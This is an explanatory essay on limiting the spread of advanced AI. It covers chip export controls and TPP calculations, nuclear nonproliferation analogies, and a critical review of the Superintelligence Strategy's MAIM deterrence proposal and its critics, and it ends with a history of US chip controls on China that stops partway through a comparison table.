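# Limiting the spread of advanced AI: deterrence between rivals and national competitiveness

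## What AI proliferation means and why it matters for deterrence

AI proliferation is the spread of advanced AI, or of the means to build it, to more states, firms, groups or individuals. Governments limit it mostly by restricting sales of specialised chips, while AI companies guard their models and choose who may use them. The vocabulary comes from nuclear policy. Since 1945 governments have tried to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and have relied on threats to restrain the states that already have them.

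*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), an influential proposal, applies both halves of that policy to AI. It combines limits on spread with a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals respond to any state's bid for sole AI dominance with preventive sabotage. The two halves depend on each other. A threat works only on those who believe it, have something to lose, and can be found. Two governments that watch each other's data centres may meet those conditions, but fifty governments and an unknown number of private groups probably do not.

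### From chips to a usable model

A frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at a given time, requires data, algorithms and compute. Compute is the processing power used to train and run the model, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers build and deploy a model. They first design a neural network and choose its data. They then train the network, which uses more compute than any other part of development. During training, thousands of linked chips process the data and adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. Developers then refine the model, for example with human feedback, and deploy it.

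Developing an AI model produces a file of weights and the software to run it. Many developers keep the file on servers they control and sell access over the internet. Customers send requests to the data centre and receive answers, but not the weights. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

This gives four points at which a government or a company can limit spread.

The earliest point of control is the chip. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why chips are easier to control than data, algorithms or trained models. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide because they draw a lot of power. Chips are physical objects, so sellers can withhold them from buyers. Officials can count chips and measure their performance. And a few firms dominate several steps of the supply chain, from design to the machines that print the circuits.

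A customer who cannot buy chips may still be able to rent them, so rented compute is a separate point of control. Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses and for how long, for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software using signals such as power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. That result comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work. A customer turned away by one company can also split the job among several companies or countries.

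Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards without the developer's involvement. Someone who steals or downloads the weights also skips the training run, the step that needed the most chips.

The last point of control is use. As long as the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, check customers' identities and close accounts. These controls no longer hold for anyone who obtains the weights. The four points are unequal because leaked weights end control over use completely and weaken control over chips, while a smuggled chip leaves the other controls in place.

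### Measuring compute

Rules on compute commonly use the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP performed during its training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Ansari points out two weaknesses in such a threshold. Regulators rely on figures that developers report themselves, and a fixed number quickly becomes outdated because the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months.

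Total processing performance (TPP) describes a chip instead of a training run. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, uses it to decide which chips need a licence. The definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

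TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum rate, in trillions per second, at which the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. Neural networks consist largely of this step. The factor of 2 is there because chipmakers count the multiplication and the addition separately in their data sheets. Bit length is the number of bits in each number the chip multiplies.

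Take the H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia. Nvidia lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the SXM version, with an asterisk. A data sheet from Nvidia (2024) explains the asterisk: the figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that saves work when many of the numbers are zero, and without it the figure is half as high. BIS counts performance without the shortcut. So the H100 does 1,979 trillion operations a second, and

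TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or about 15,800.

The 16-bit figure gives the same TPP. The chip does about half as many operations, 989.5 trillion, on numbers twice as long, and 989.5 × 16 is again 15,832. When the results for different bit lengths differ, BIS uses the highest. Under the February 2025 text, a TPP of 4,800 was enough to put a data-centre chip in the most tightly controlled class, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that.

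Running at its 8-bit peak without a break, one H100 would need about 160 years to perform 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand of them would need about six days, though real training runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. TPP doesn't capture these delays because it measures only arithmetic, so a chip with a high score can still be slow if its memory or its links to other chips are slow. BIS has a separate entry for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to AI processors.

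### Punishment and denial

To deter someone is to persuade them that acting will leave them worse off than holding back. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to retaliate, so that the attacker would regret even a successful attack. Deterrence by denial means convincing the attacker that the attempt will fail, as good air defences or well-secured computer networks might. Punishment requires the defender to know who attacked and to be able to reach something the attacker values. Denial can work even on an attacker who does not care about retaliation, provided he cares about succeeding.

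Mutual assured destruction is the extreme case of punishment. Each of two nuclear powers can absorb a first strike and still destroy the other, so neither gains by striking first. This makes defences dangerous, because if one side could shoot down most incoming missiles, its rival would lose the ability to retaliate and might feel pressed to act early. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this reasoning in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited such defences. Hendrycks and colleagues take the treaty as a model for keeping AI projects mutually vulnerable.

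This logic doesn't apply to a terrorist group, which has no cities to lose, can hide, and may even welcome retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore rely on threats to restrain what great powers intend to do, and on controls to limit what "rogue actors" are able to do. They also count small pariah states as rogue actors, but here the argument is weaker, because a pariah government has territory, an army and its own survival to lose. They reason that such actors are less predictable, which makes deterrence less reliable but hardly shows that it is impossible.

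### The nuclear bargain and the comparison with uranium

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament.

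An earlier attempt, the Baruch Plan of 1946, would have put all dangerous nuclear activity under the control of an international body, but it failed. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, cites Boudreaux and colleagues' explanation that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance, whereas the NPT became possible once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in stopping further spread. If that is right, mutual vulnerability came before the agreement on proliferation, and AI may not repeat that sequence. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that some arms-control agreements rest partly on accepted parity, while a race that might give its winner a lasting monopoly gives the leader little reason for restraint.

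Several writers have nonetheless drafted an AI version of the bargain. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which countries that commit to safe and secure practices and pass verification may buy large numbers of state-of-the-art chips. The chips offered as a reward are also the source of the danger. Nuclear diplomats could rely on a physical distinction, because ordinary reactor fuel contains far too little of the fissile form of uranium for a bomb. No comparable physical difference separates a chip that trains a medical model from one that trains a model for designing weapons.

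Much of the case for export controls rests on comparing chips with uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium. The two are closely alike in some respects. Both are physical and scarce, and both require a difficult industrial process that few can carry out. Quantity also matters for both, since more fissile material allows a larger explosion and more compute generally yields a more capable model. Chips could even be easier to control in one respect, because they are designed products and their makers could in principle build in checks on where they are and what they do. Ansari cites an estimate that the more ambitious mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and a further four years to spread widely enough.

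One objection to the nuclear comparison is that chips are ordinary civilian goods. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has made it most loudly. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*, he told Stanford students that a billion people have Nvidia's graphics processors and that he recommends them to his family, which he would not do with atomic bombs. This is a good argument against equating a chip with a bomb. It is a weaker argument against comparing chips with uranium, which also has a large civilian use, and most of those billion people own something much weaker than an H100. Still, AI is used in many more industries than nuclear power ever was, so restricting chips affects many more innocent buyers.

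Unlike uranium, which for practical purposes does not age, a stockpile of chips also loses value within a few years. Nvidia, citing April 2026 benchmarks by the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the cost of running one open model at about $0.09 per million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) on an H100 and $0.02 on the newer B200. The two tests used different software, so the chip may not account for the whole gap. Aging helps a country that controls the newest chips, since smuggled older chips matter less each year, but it also means that officials must keep revising their rules.

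The most serious difference between compute and enriched uranium is that a training run turns compute into a file that anyone can download and copy. Hatz notes that Sastry and colleagues concede that released weights have no direct nuclear parallel and may undermine controls on hardware. They add that chips, unlike uranium, emit no radiation that a detector could find. They therefore borrow only the general idea of controlling a scarce input from nuclear policy. Hatz defends this limited borrowing, arguing that a nuclear precedent can be useful even where it only shows what will fail. Gibbons (2026) is more critical and contends in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

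### Nonproliferation, denial and competitiveness

Limiting the spread of AI can serve two aims, nonproliferation and denial, which public debate treats as one. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI capabilities from actors whom threats cannot deter, above all terrorists and small hostile states. Denial means holding back a rival great power's AI. (This is different from deterrence by denial, which means discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to succeed.) The same export licence can serve both aims, which is one reason people confuse them.

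At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". NDTV's *'Lunacy': Jensen Huang Slams Dario Amodei's 'Nukes To North Korea' AI Chip* reports the remark and Huang's reply that the analogy was "lunacy". The comparison likens China, a nuclear-armed great power that the United States has deterred for decades, to a small hostile state. Belfield similarly calls the American chip controls of October 2022 the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime, although they restricted exports to China and so were mainly a way to deny chips to a rival.

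The distinction affects who can be expected to help and what counts as success. China has its own reasons to keep AI-designed pathogens away from terrorists, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope that it would guard its chips for that purpose, much as Russia accepted American help in securing Soviet weapons material after 1991. But China has no reason to help with denial and strong reasons to build its own chips. Denial can succeed by degrees, since keeping a rival two years behind instead of one is a gain, whereas a single public release of dangerous weights can permanently defeat nonproliferation. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore think such a release may be far worse than theft by a rival superpower. Someone mainly interested in denial would presumably reverse that ranking.

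Limits of either kind also affect the country that imposes them. Its competitiveness in AI includes its firms' sales and share of world markets, its pace of innovation, its domestic production, and adoption, meaning how widely its businesses, public bodies and armed forces use AI. Huang emphasises market share and wants the world's AI to run on American hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues emphasise adoption, noting that Britain introduced the tank in the First World War but Germany used it more systematically in the Second. They also emphasise domestic production, because the West buys its best AI chips from Taiwan, which China might invade.

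The same policy can help some parts of competitiveness and harm others. A ban on chip exports immediately lowers sales, but it may also leave more chips for buyers at home and give the excluded country a reason to develop a competing product. A subsidised domestic factory makes supply safer but raises the cost of each chip. Anyone who claims that a restriction helps or harms competitiveness therefore has to specify which part they mean and over how many years.

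## The Superintelligence Strategy: deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

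"Superintelligence Strategy" argues against three policies that already had supporters. The first is to leave developers, chips and models unrestricted, which the paper rejects because terrorists could then obtain AI that helps to make weapons. The second is a voluntary halt once models become dangerous. The paper argues that a halt would be unlikely to hold, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it and neither side could verify that the other had stopped. The third is an American "Manhattan Project" to reach superintelligence first, which the paper traces to a 2024 report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body to Congress. China could watch such a project by satellite and, the paper argues, would probably not wait quietly for the Americans to finish.

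### Why a rival would resort to sabotage

If only one state had superintelligence, it could develop every later weapon faster than its rivals. Some of those weapons, such as a cyberweapon able to destroy a country's infrastructure in a single attack, would let it defeat rivals without disabling their nuclear deterrents. Others might make those deterrents useless. Sensors able to track submarines throughout the oceans would expose those carrying nuclear missiles, and a good enough missile defence would stop the missiles that survived a first strike.

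This would matter less if rivals stayed close behind, but Hendrycks and colleagues fear that intelligence recursion would let the leader pull away. In intelligence recursion, AI systems do AI research without human researchers, and each generation builds the next. Suppose one AI does first-rate research at 100 times human speed and its owner runs 10,000 copies. In theory, the copies would match the output of a million researchers. Much of that output might be wasted, but even a tenfold overall speed-up would fit ten years of progress into one. A country that began six months before its rival would then make five years of progress, at the old rate, before the rival started.

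The rival is in danger whether or not the project goes as planned. It faces domination if the leader keeps control of its superintelligence, and if the leader loses control, it faces the same uncontrolled AI as everyone else. Hendrycks and his co-authors consider loss of control the likely result of a recursion at full speed. Promises of peaceful use would do little to reassure the rival. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that Russia would take no comfort from such promises by the United States.

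The rival can also sabotage the project. Frontier training needs huge data centres, and nothing currently protects an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as normal and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal insiders could still sabotage it. A government that understands this should expect rivals to disable its project before completion, and so has little reason to begin. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation MAIM and consider it the default, which requires no treaty, only that governments recognise they are in it.

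Superintelligence Strategy mentions two precedents for preventive action. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials in the early 1960s seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Frightened people do consider prevention, but the American government carried out neither attack. China tested its first bomb in 1964, and the United States has lived with a nuclear-armed China since.

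*Superintelligence Strategy* is partly a prediction and partly advice. It denies advocating attacks, and compares its analysis to that of Cold War analysts who studied mutual assured destruction without wanting a nuclear war. But it advises states to improve their means of sabotage and to keep AI projects vulnerable. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, complain that the prediction and the advice are hard to tell apart. The distinction matters because someone can think MAIM would be good but doubt it will happen, or the reverse.

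### The escalation ladder

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes an escalation ladder that ranks hostile acts from quiet to violent. The lowest rung is espionage against a developer's staff, devices and buildings. The next is covert sabotage, which includes stealing weights, making chips fail more often, and interfering with training so that the finished model performs worse than expected. Training runs are unpredictable anyway, so the developer may blame bad luck. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants come next, followed by physical attacks on the same targets. The highest rungs are threats to things unrelated to AI, and wider war. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary.

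An escalation ladder gives both sides chances to stop. A state that doubts its rival's resolve can learn from a cyberattack that the rival is serious, and back down before anyone fires a missile.

### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues expect MAIM to need upkeep, as nuclear deterrence did. They want each side to make clear which projects it will not tolerate and how it would respond, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a war. The paper does not precisely define the threshold for an intolerable project. Hendrycks later gave the example, on X, of a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research.

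Superintelligence Strategy also recommends that states develop more ways to disable AI projects by cyberattack, so that no leader has to choose between a missile strike and doing nothing. It recommends building new data centres far from cities, as missile silos were, to protect the population if the centres are attacked.

Governments would also need to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only answers customers' questions. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to give each side the leverage to demand inspections. To protect trade secrets from human inspectors, they suggest that AI systems could one day examine code on site and report only whether the facility complies, though they admit this is speculative.

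The least intuitive advice in *Superintelligence Strategy* is that states should not harden their data centres against attack. Drawing on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the paper argues that a state fortifying its largest data centre looks as if it is preparing a bid for AI dominance, and that even a rumour of fortification might frighten a rival into acting. It therefore proposes formal understandings against fortification. A government that agreed would be leaving some of its most valuable industrial sites open to attack by its main adversary, which could be difficult to defend to voters.

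"Superintelligence Strategy" treats the standoff as temporary. The hope is that verification will improve while it lasts, and that countries made richer by ordinary AI will eventually undertake a slow recursion together, under joint supervision. Ideally, the accepted risk of losing control would stay near three in a million, the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set for the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

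### Limiting what rogue actors can do

The division between constraining the intent of great powers and limiting the capability of rogue actors is not strict. A threat of sabotage influences intent, but carrying it out destroys capability. The two parts are also linked by the supply of chips, since Hendrycks and colleagues think that MAIM would lose its value if extremists or rogue regimes acquired many chips. They propose three levers.

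Compute security means knowing where every high-end chip is. Sellers would apply for a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer, though firms with a good record could skip the licence if they reported every resale. More officers would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and the disposal of old chips would be verified. New firmware could let chips report their approximate location.

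As evidence that this would limit rogue actors, the paper cites a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to make a model and its scores on standard tests. The correlation is a good reason to think that a group without chips cannot train a frontier model, but it has little bearing on a group that downloads a finished one.

Information security would protect model weights and research ideas from that group. Companies would limit access to the weights to staff who need it, and watch for employees who might release them on principle. Governments would help vet recruits and share what they know about hackers' methods. Superintelligence Strategy also calls for an international ban on releasing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

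Superintelligence Strategy calls for protection that would stop a well-funded terrorist organisation, but considers protection against a superpower implausible. It argues that closing every route open to a superpower's spies could take years of extreme effort and would deprive the United States of the foreign researchers on whom its companies depend. It says Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, but gives no source for this figure. It adds that many other employees would struggle to get a security clearance. Removing all these people would drive them abroad, and the remaining staff would have to move to an isolated site.

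This argument concerns the drawbacks of a complete lockdown. A company could presumably guard its weights much better without dismissing anyone for their nationality, because a file is easier to isolate than a research idea that hundreds of people know. But *Superintelligence Strategy* gives another reason to stop short of a complete lockdown. It predicts that extreme secrecy would make sabotage more likely, because a rival that can no longer see into a project may assume the worst about it.

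The remaining lever, AI security, is the set of safeguards a developer can apply while the model's weights stay on its servers. For example, a developer could check users' identities and give a virologist with a legitimate need answers that it would refuse an anonymous account. Governments would test these safeguards, partly because much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is classified. *Superintelligence Strategy* favors legal liability over licensing, arguing that best practice changes too fast for regulators. If someone used a model to build a weapon of mass destruction, the law would presume the model's developer partly responsible.

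These measures are meant to give governments time to stockpile protective equipment and repair vulnerable infrastructure. They are not meant to work perfectly or permanently.

### Competing without a monopoly

If no state may bid for dominance, rivals will compete in other ways, and Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to do well at them. They worry most about its dependence on Taiwanese chips. They say that many analysts put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan within ten years in double digits, and that China spends as much on its chip industry every year as the United States committed in the CHIPS Act, its 2022 subsidy law. They want subsidies to cover the extra cost of making chips in America.

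*Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for easier immigration for AI scientists, separate from the wider debate over border policy. In a 2020 survey it cites, 60% of non-citizens with AI doctorates working in the United States reported significant trouble with the immigration system. This fits the paper's position on security, since a country that needs Chinese researchers has to let them into its laboratories and give them visas without long delays.

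*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that the armed forces have a drone supply chain free of Chinese parts and use AI in cyber operations and command. A person would have to approve any attack that might escalate a conflict, though not every minor engagement.

The plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* complicates deterrence, because a country that builds chip factories and data centres for its economy looks, from the outside, much like one preparing an intelligence recursion. In such a recursion, AI systems do AI research on their own. The paper does not discuss this problem at length.

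### Would a rival see the danger in time?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that any state would gain the monopoly that sabotage is meant to prevent. When they wrote, they estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States. They also argue that China could probably steal models it could not build, and that nuclear forces might survive even against a much stronger AI. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the present gap is a poor guide, because a recursion could turn a lead of months into a decisive one.

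This makes MAIM depend on how fast a recursion moves. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that a recursion might move too quickly for outsiders to detect it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. For MAIM to hold, the recursion has to be fast enough to turn a small lead into a monopoly, yet slow enough for a foreign intelligence service to catch it. Delaney's later reassessment, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, says that a transition over months to years would probably meet both conditions. Even if so, MAIM is the default only within a certain range of speeds.

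In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written for the research institute RAND, Mazarr expects an even slower process. He thinks superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, and that discoveries will often take years to become usable advantages. On that view, no single moment would give one state hegemony or justify an attack.

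Even if a recursion takes months, a rival has to decide when it has started. AI already does part of the work of AI research, and its share can grow gradually. Critics call this salami slicing, because the leader advances in steps that are each too small to fight over. MIRI adds that a red line at full automation of AI research leaves almost no margin for error. An earlier line would be hard to draw, because a model that is better at ordinary programming is probably better at AI research too.

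Hendrycks and Khoja respond that deterrence can work without exact lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring nuclear retaliation, and no rival seems eager to find out how destructive it would have to be. But everyone would notice such an attack, whereas a government that cannot tell whether a foreign laboratory has automated 70% or 95% of its research has no clear event to react to. Delaney offers a closer comparison, airspace incursions, which come in degrees as automation does. NATO has never said exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before an ally shoots it down, and Russia is presumably more careful as a result. Even so, both sides can see an incursion on radar, while a rival's progress in automating research is harder to observe.

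Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine Hendrycks edits, that a rival's AI progress is hard to observe. Chips and data centres are easiest to watch, but a new algorithm may matter more. Senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, having needed much less infrastructure than American developers of frontier models. Arnold adds that a spy agency would have many laboratories to follow, and that spying to monitor a rival is hard to distinguish from spying to steal its secrets.

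A false alarm or a missed threat could be disastrous. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new model design and do nothing. Since each side knows the other could strike in error, each has a reason to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that these dangers are real but say that any race for superintelligence would carry them, with or without MAIM. They are partly right, since a government that feared subjugation might act on bad evidence even without the doctrine. But the doctrine may still add to the dangers, because leaders who have come to see sabotage as a legitimate response to recursion will probably need less evidence before they order it.

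Inspections would help, but MIRI considers MAIM's way of securing them circular. A state must be able to detect violations before it can threaten violators, yet under MAIM it secures inspections by making threats. Espionage may provide the needed detection for now, since Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most laboratories as remarkably lax. Deterrence would then depend on poor security that the laboratories have strong commercial reasons to fix.

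Wildeford and Delaney suspect that neither Washington nor Beijing would trust its spies' reports enough to risk a war. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rival technology and cyber commands routinely prepare attacks on it. This answers only half of the objection, because a state can prepare an attack for years without deciding to carry it out. Mazarr cites reports that Chinese experts see AI competition as a gradual contest in which wide adoption matters as much as having the best model. If they continue to think so, China might not act even if it had the evidence and the means.

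### Would the threat deter?

A leader who expects sabotage may decide that they might as well carry on. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) observe that a state that gives in loses its AI programme, and that a state that refuses and is sabotaged loses much the same thing.

A little algebra makes the objection clearer. Let V be the value of success, p the chance that the project survives sabotage, and C the extra harm that an attack does beyond the loss of the project. If giving up counts as zero, carrying on is worth

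pV − (1 − p)C

and the threat deters only if C is greater than pV/(1 − p). If sabotage works nine times out of ten, C must exceed a ninth of V. For a government that takes V to be permanent dominance, that is an enormous penalty. If C is close to zero, any chance of survival makes the attempt worthwhile.

MIRI doubts that sabotage would work nearly so often. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have hit. In the tabletop exercises the essay describes, American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued at a slower pace, though the essay notes that the sample was small. If sabotage can only delay a project, a state that wants to raise C has to threaten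 things other than AI. It would then be relying on punishment more than denial, with a greater risk of war.

In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races regardless. Such a state would have to spend heavily on hardening, might choose less risky methods than recursion, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. These would be real gains, but smaller than the stalemate described in the original paper. They also say that in practice no state that expected such a response would race at all costs, a claim that remains in dispute.

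They could have given a stronger answer. Giving up is worth more than zero if the rival also gives up, because the leader then has less to fear from the rival's superintelligence. Delaney uses this point when he suggests that if China were worried enough to attack American projects, it would probably agree to limit its own. The threat would then be a way to obtain and enforce a bargain, and most of the difficulty would shift to verification.

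Wildeford and Delaney also raise the problem of attribution. A nuclear attack has an obvious author, whereas an attack involving AI may not. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because a developer who expects sabotage has a reason to hold back whether or not the saboteur can be identified. This is correct but incomplete, since they also want early, mild attacks to warn a state that it has crossed a line. Secrecy makes these attacks safe, but an anonymous attack is a poor warning, and it conveys no warning at all if the victim mistakes it for faulty hardware. A victim who guesses wrong about the attacker might also retaliate against the wrong country.

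Sabotage might also be too dangerous to threaten. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney argue that China might therefore prefer risking American dominance to risking nuclear war. According to Mazarr, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran, unlike China and the United States, had no nuclear weapons to deter such efforts.

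Rehman and colleagues also object that the threats are "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, since the state seeking total dominance is the one coercing others. Their answer is persuasive if the target is in fact doing this. But an American company training a better model for its customers would not see itself as seeking dominance, and most governments today regard training a model as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but until norms change, the first state to strike will look like the aggressor.

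### Estimates and alternatives since the reply

Delaney puts the chance that the prediction comes true at about 25%, which he gets by multiplying three estimates. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down. These are one analyst's judgements, and he acknowledges that China's willingness to attack depends partly on how it expects the Americans to respond. If he is roughly right, MAIM is not likely enough to be called the default, but planners should still take it into account.

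It is harder to say whether this would be desirable. Delaney thinks the answer depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how one feels about sharing the future with China. Someone who thinks safety is nearly hopeless without a long pause might accept some risk of missile strikes to get one.

The RAND critics have since proposed alternatives. Under Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would watch foreign progress closely and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. The United States would above all make its AI industry and society hard to disable, for example by hiding, dispersing and hardening data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting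 Stability*, likewise rely on a more resilient AI industry to deter conflict without disrupting American progress.

This is close to the opposite of what Hendrycks and colleagues advise, and both sides appeal to the Cold War. Mazarr argues that peace then depended on each side's ability to retaliate after a first strike, whereas MAIM makes first strikes the normal means of enforcement. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that MAIM works by pre-emption, and say they drew the nuclear parallel mainly to explain the idea. But they still advise against hardening, and on this point the parallel is misleading. The superpowers left their cities exposed but took great care to protect their missiles, because exposed missiles give an enemy a reason to strike first. An AI project that might soon produce a decisive weapon arguably resembles the missiles more than the cities.

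Mazarr's plan also has a weakness, because hardening data centres is reassuring only if he is right that progress will be gradual. If a recursion did produce a sudden lead, hidden and fortified American data centres would be what China had most reason to fear, and Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to suffice.

MIRI would keep the threats but draw the red line earlier. States would deter one another from making the most advanced chips, or from gathering enough of them in one place to train a frontier model, rather than waiting for automated research. Foreign governments can observe factories and large data centres much more easily than they can judge what an AI can do. However, everyone would have to wait longer for some of the benefits of advanced AI.

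## American chip controls on China, 2022 to 2026

The United States began restricting sales of AI chips to China in October 2022, more than two years before *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared. The aim was mainly to deny China the technology. A few weeks before the first rule, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, and the country needed as large a lead as possible. Donald Trump's second administration has kept most of the rules but loosened those on finished chips, partly because it hopes Chinese developers will come to rely on American technology.

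### Thresholds, and chips designed to fit under them

Under the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule of 7 October 2022, exporters needed a licence to send China chips above a certain performance or equipment for advanced chip factories, and Americans needed one to help those factories. In most cases, BIS's default was to refuse a licence. The rule also applied to chips made abroad, because BIS claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology or software, which practically every advanced chip factory uses. It could therefore cover processors that Nvidia designs in California but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes.

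A chip needed a licence if its arithmetic score, calculated much as TPP is now, reached 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. BIS included the data rate because slow links leave chips idle during training. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links carry exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

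About a month later Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers, the same processor with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. It still scored 4,992, but it no longer needed a licence. Nvidia also slowed the H100's links and called the result the H800. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, the basis for R1, on 2,048 H800s, using software that partly made up for the slower links.

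In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition on links. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself to require a licence, so the A800 and H800 both needed one. BIS also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls in the most tightly controlled class if its density is 5.92 or more. This prevents a manufacturer from avoiding the controls by splitting a powerful design into small chips, each under the TPP limit, for the customer to wire together. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of 3,958, below 4,800, but its area would also be a quarter as large, so its density would still be about 19.

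A less strict class, for which exporters must at least notify BIS before shipping, starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, stayed just outside it. The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second on about 814 square millimetres of silicon, so

TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368

performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

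The TPP is 32 short of 2,400, and the density is a little short of 3.2.

Neither measure includes memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100 has. Memory speed matters for inference (running a finished model) because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory to write each token. When the chip serves one user at a time, this reading usually limits its speed. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it can read those weights about 57 times a second. The H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it can read them about 48 times. The H20 could therefore answer a single user slightly faster with only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, although the H100 is much faster at training and at serving many users at once.

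| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Links (gigabytes a second) | Memory (gigabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | about 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | about 2,000 |
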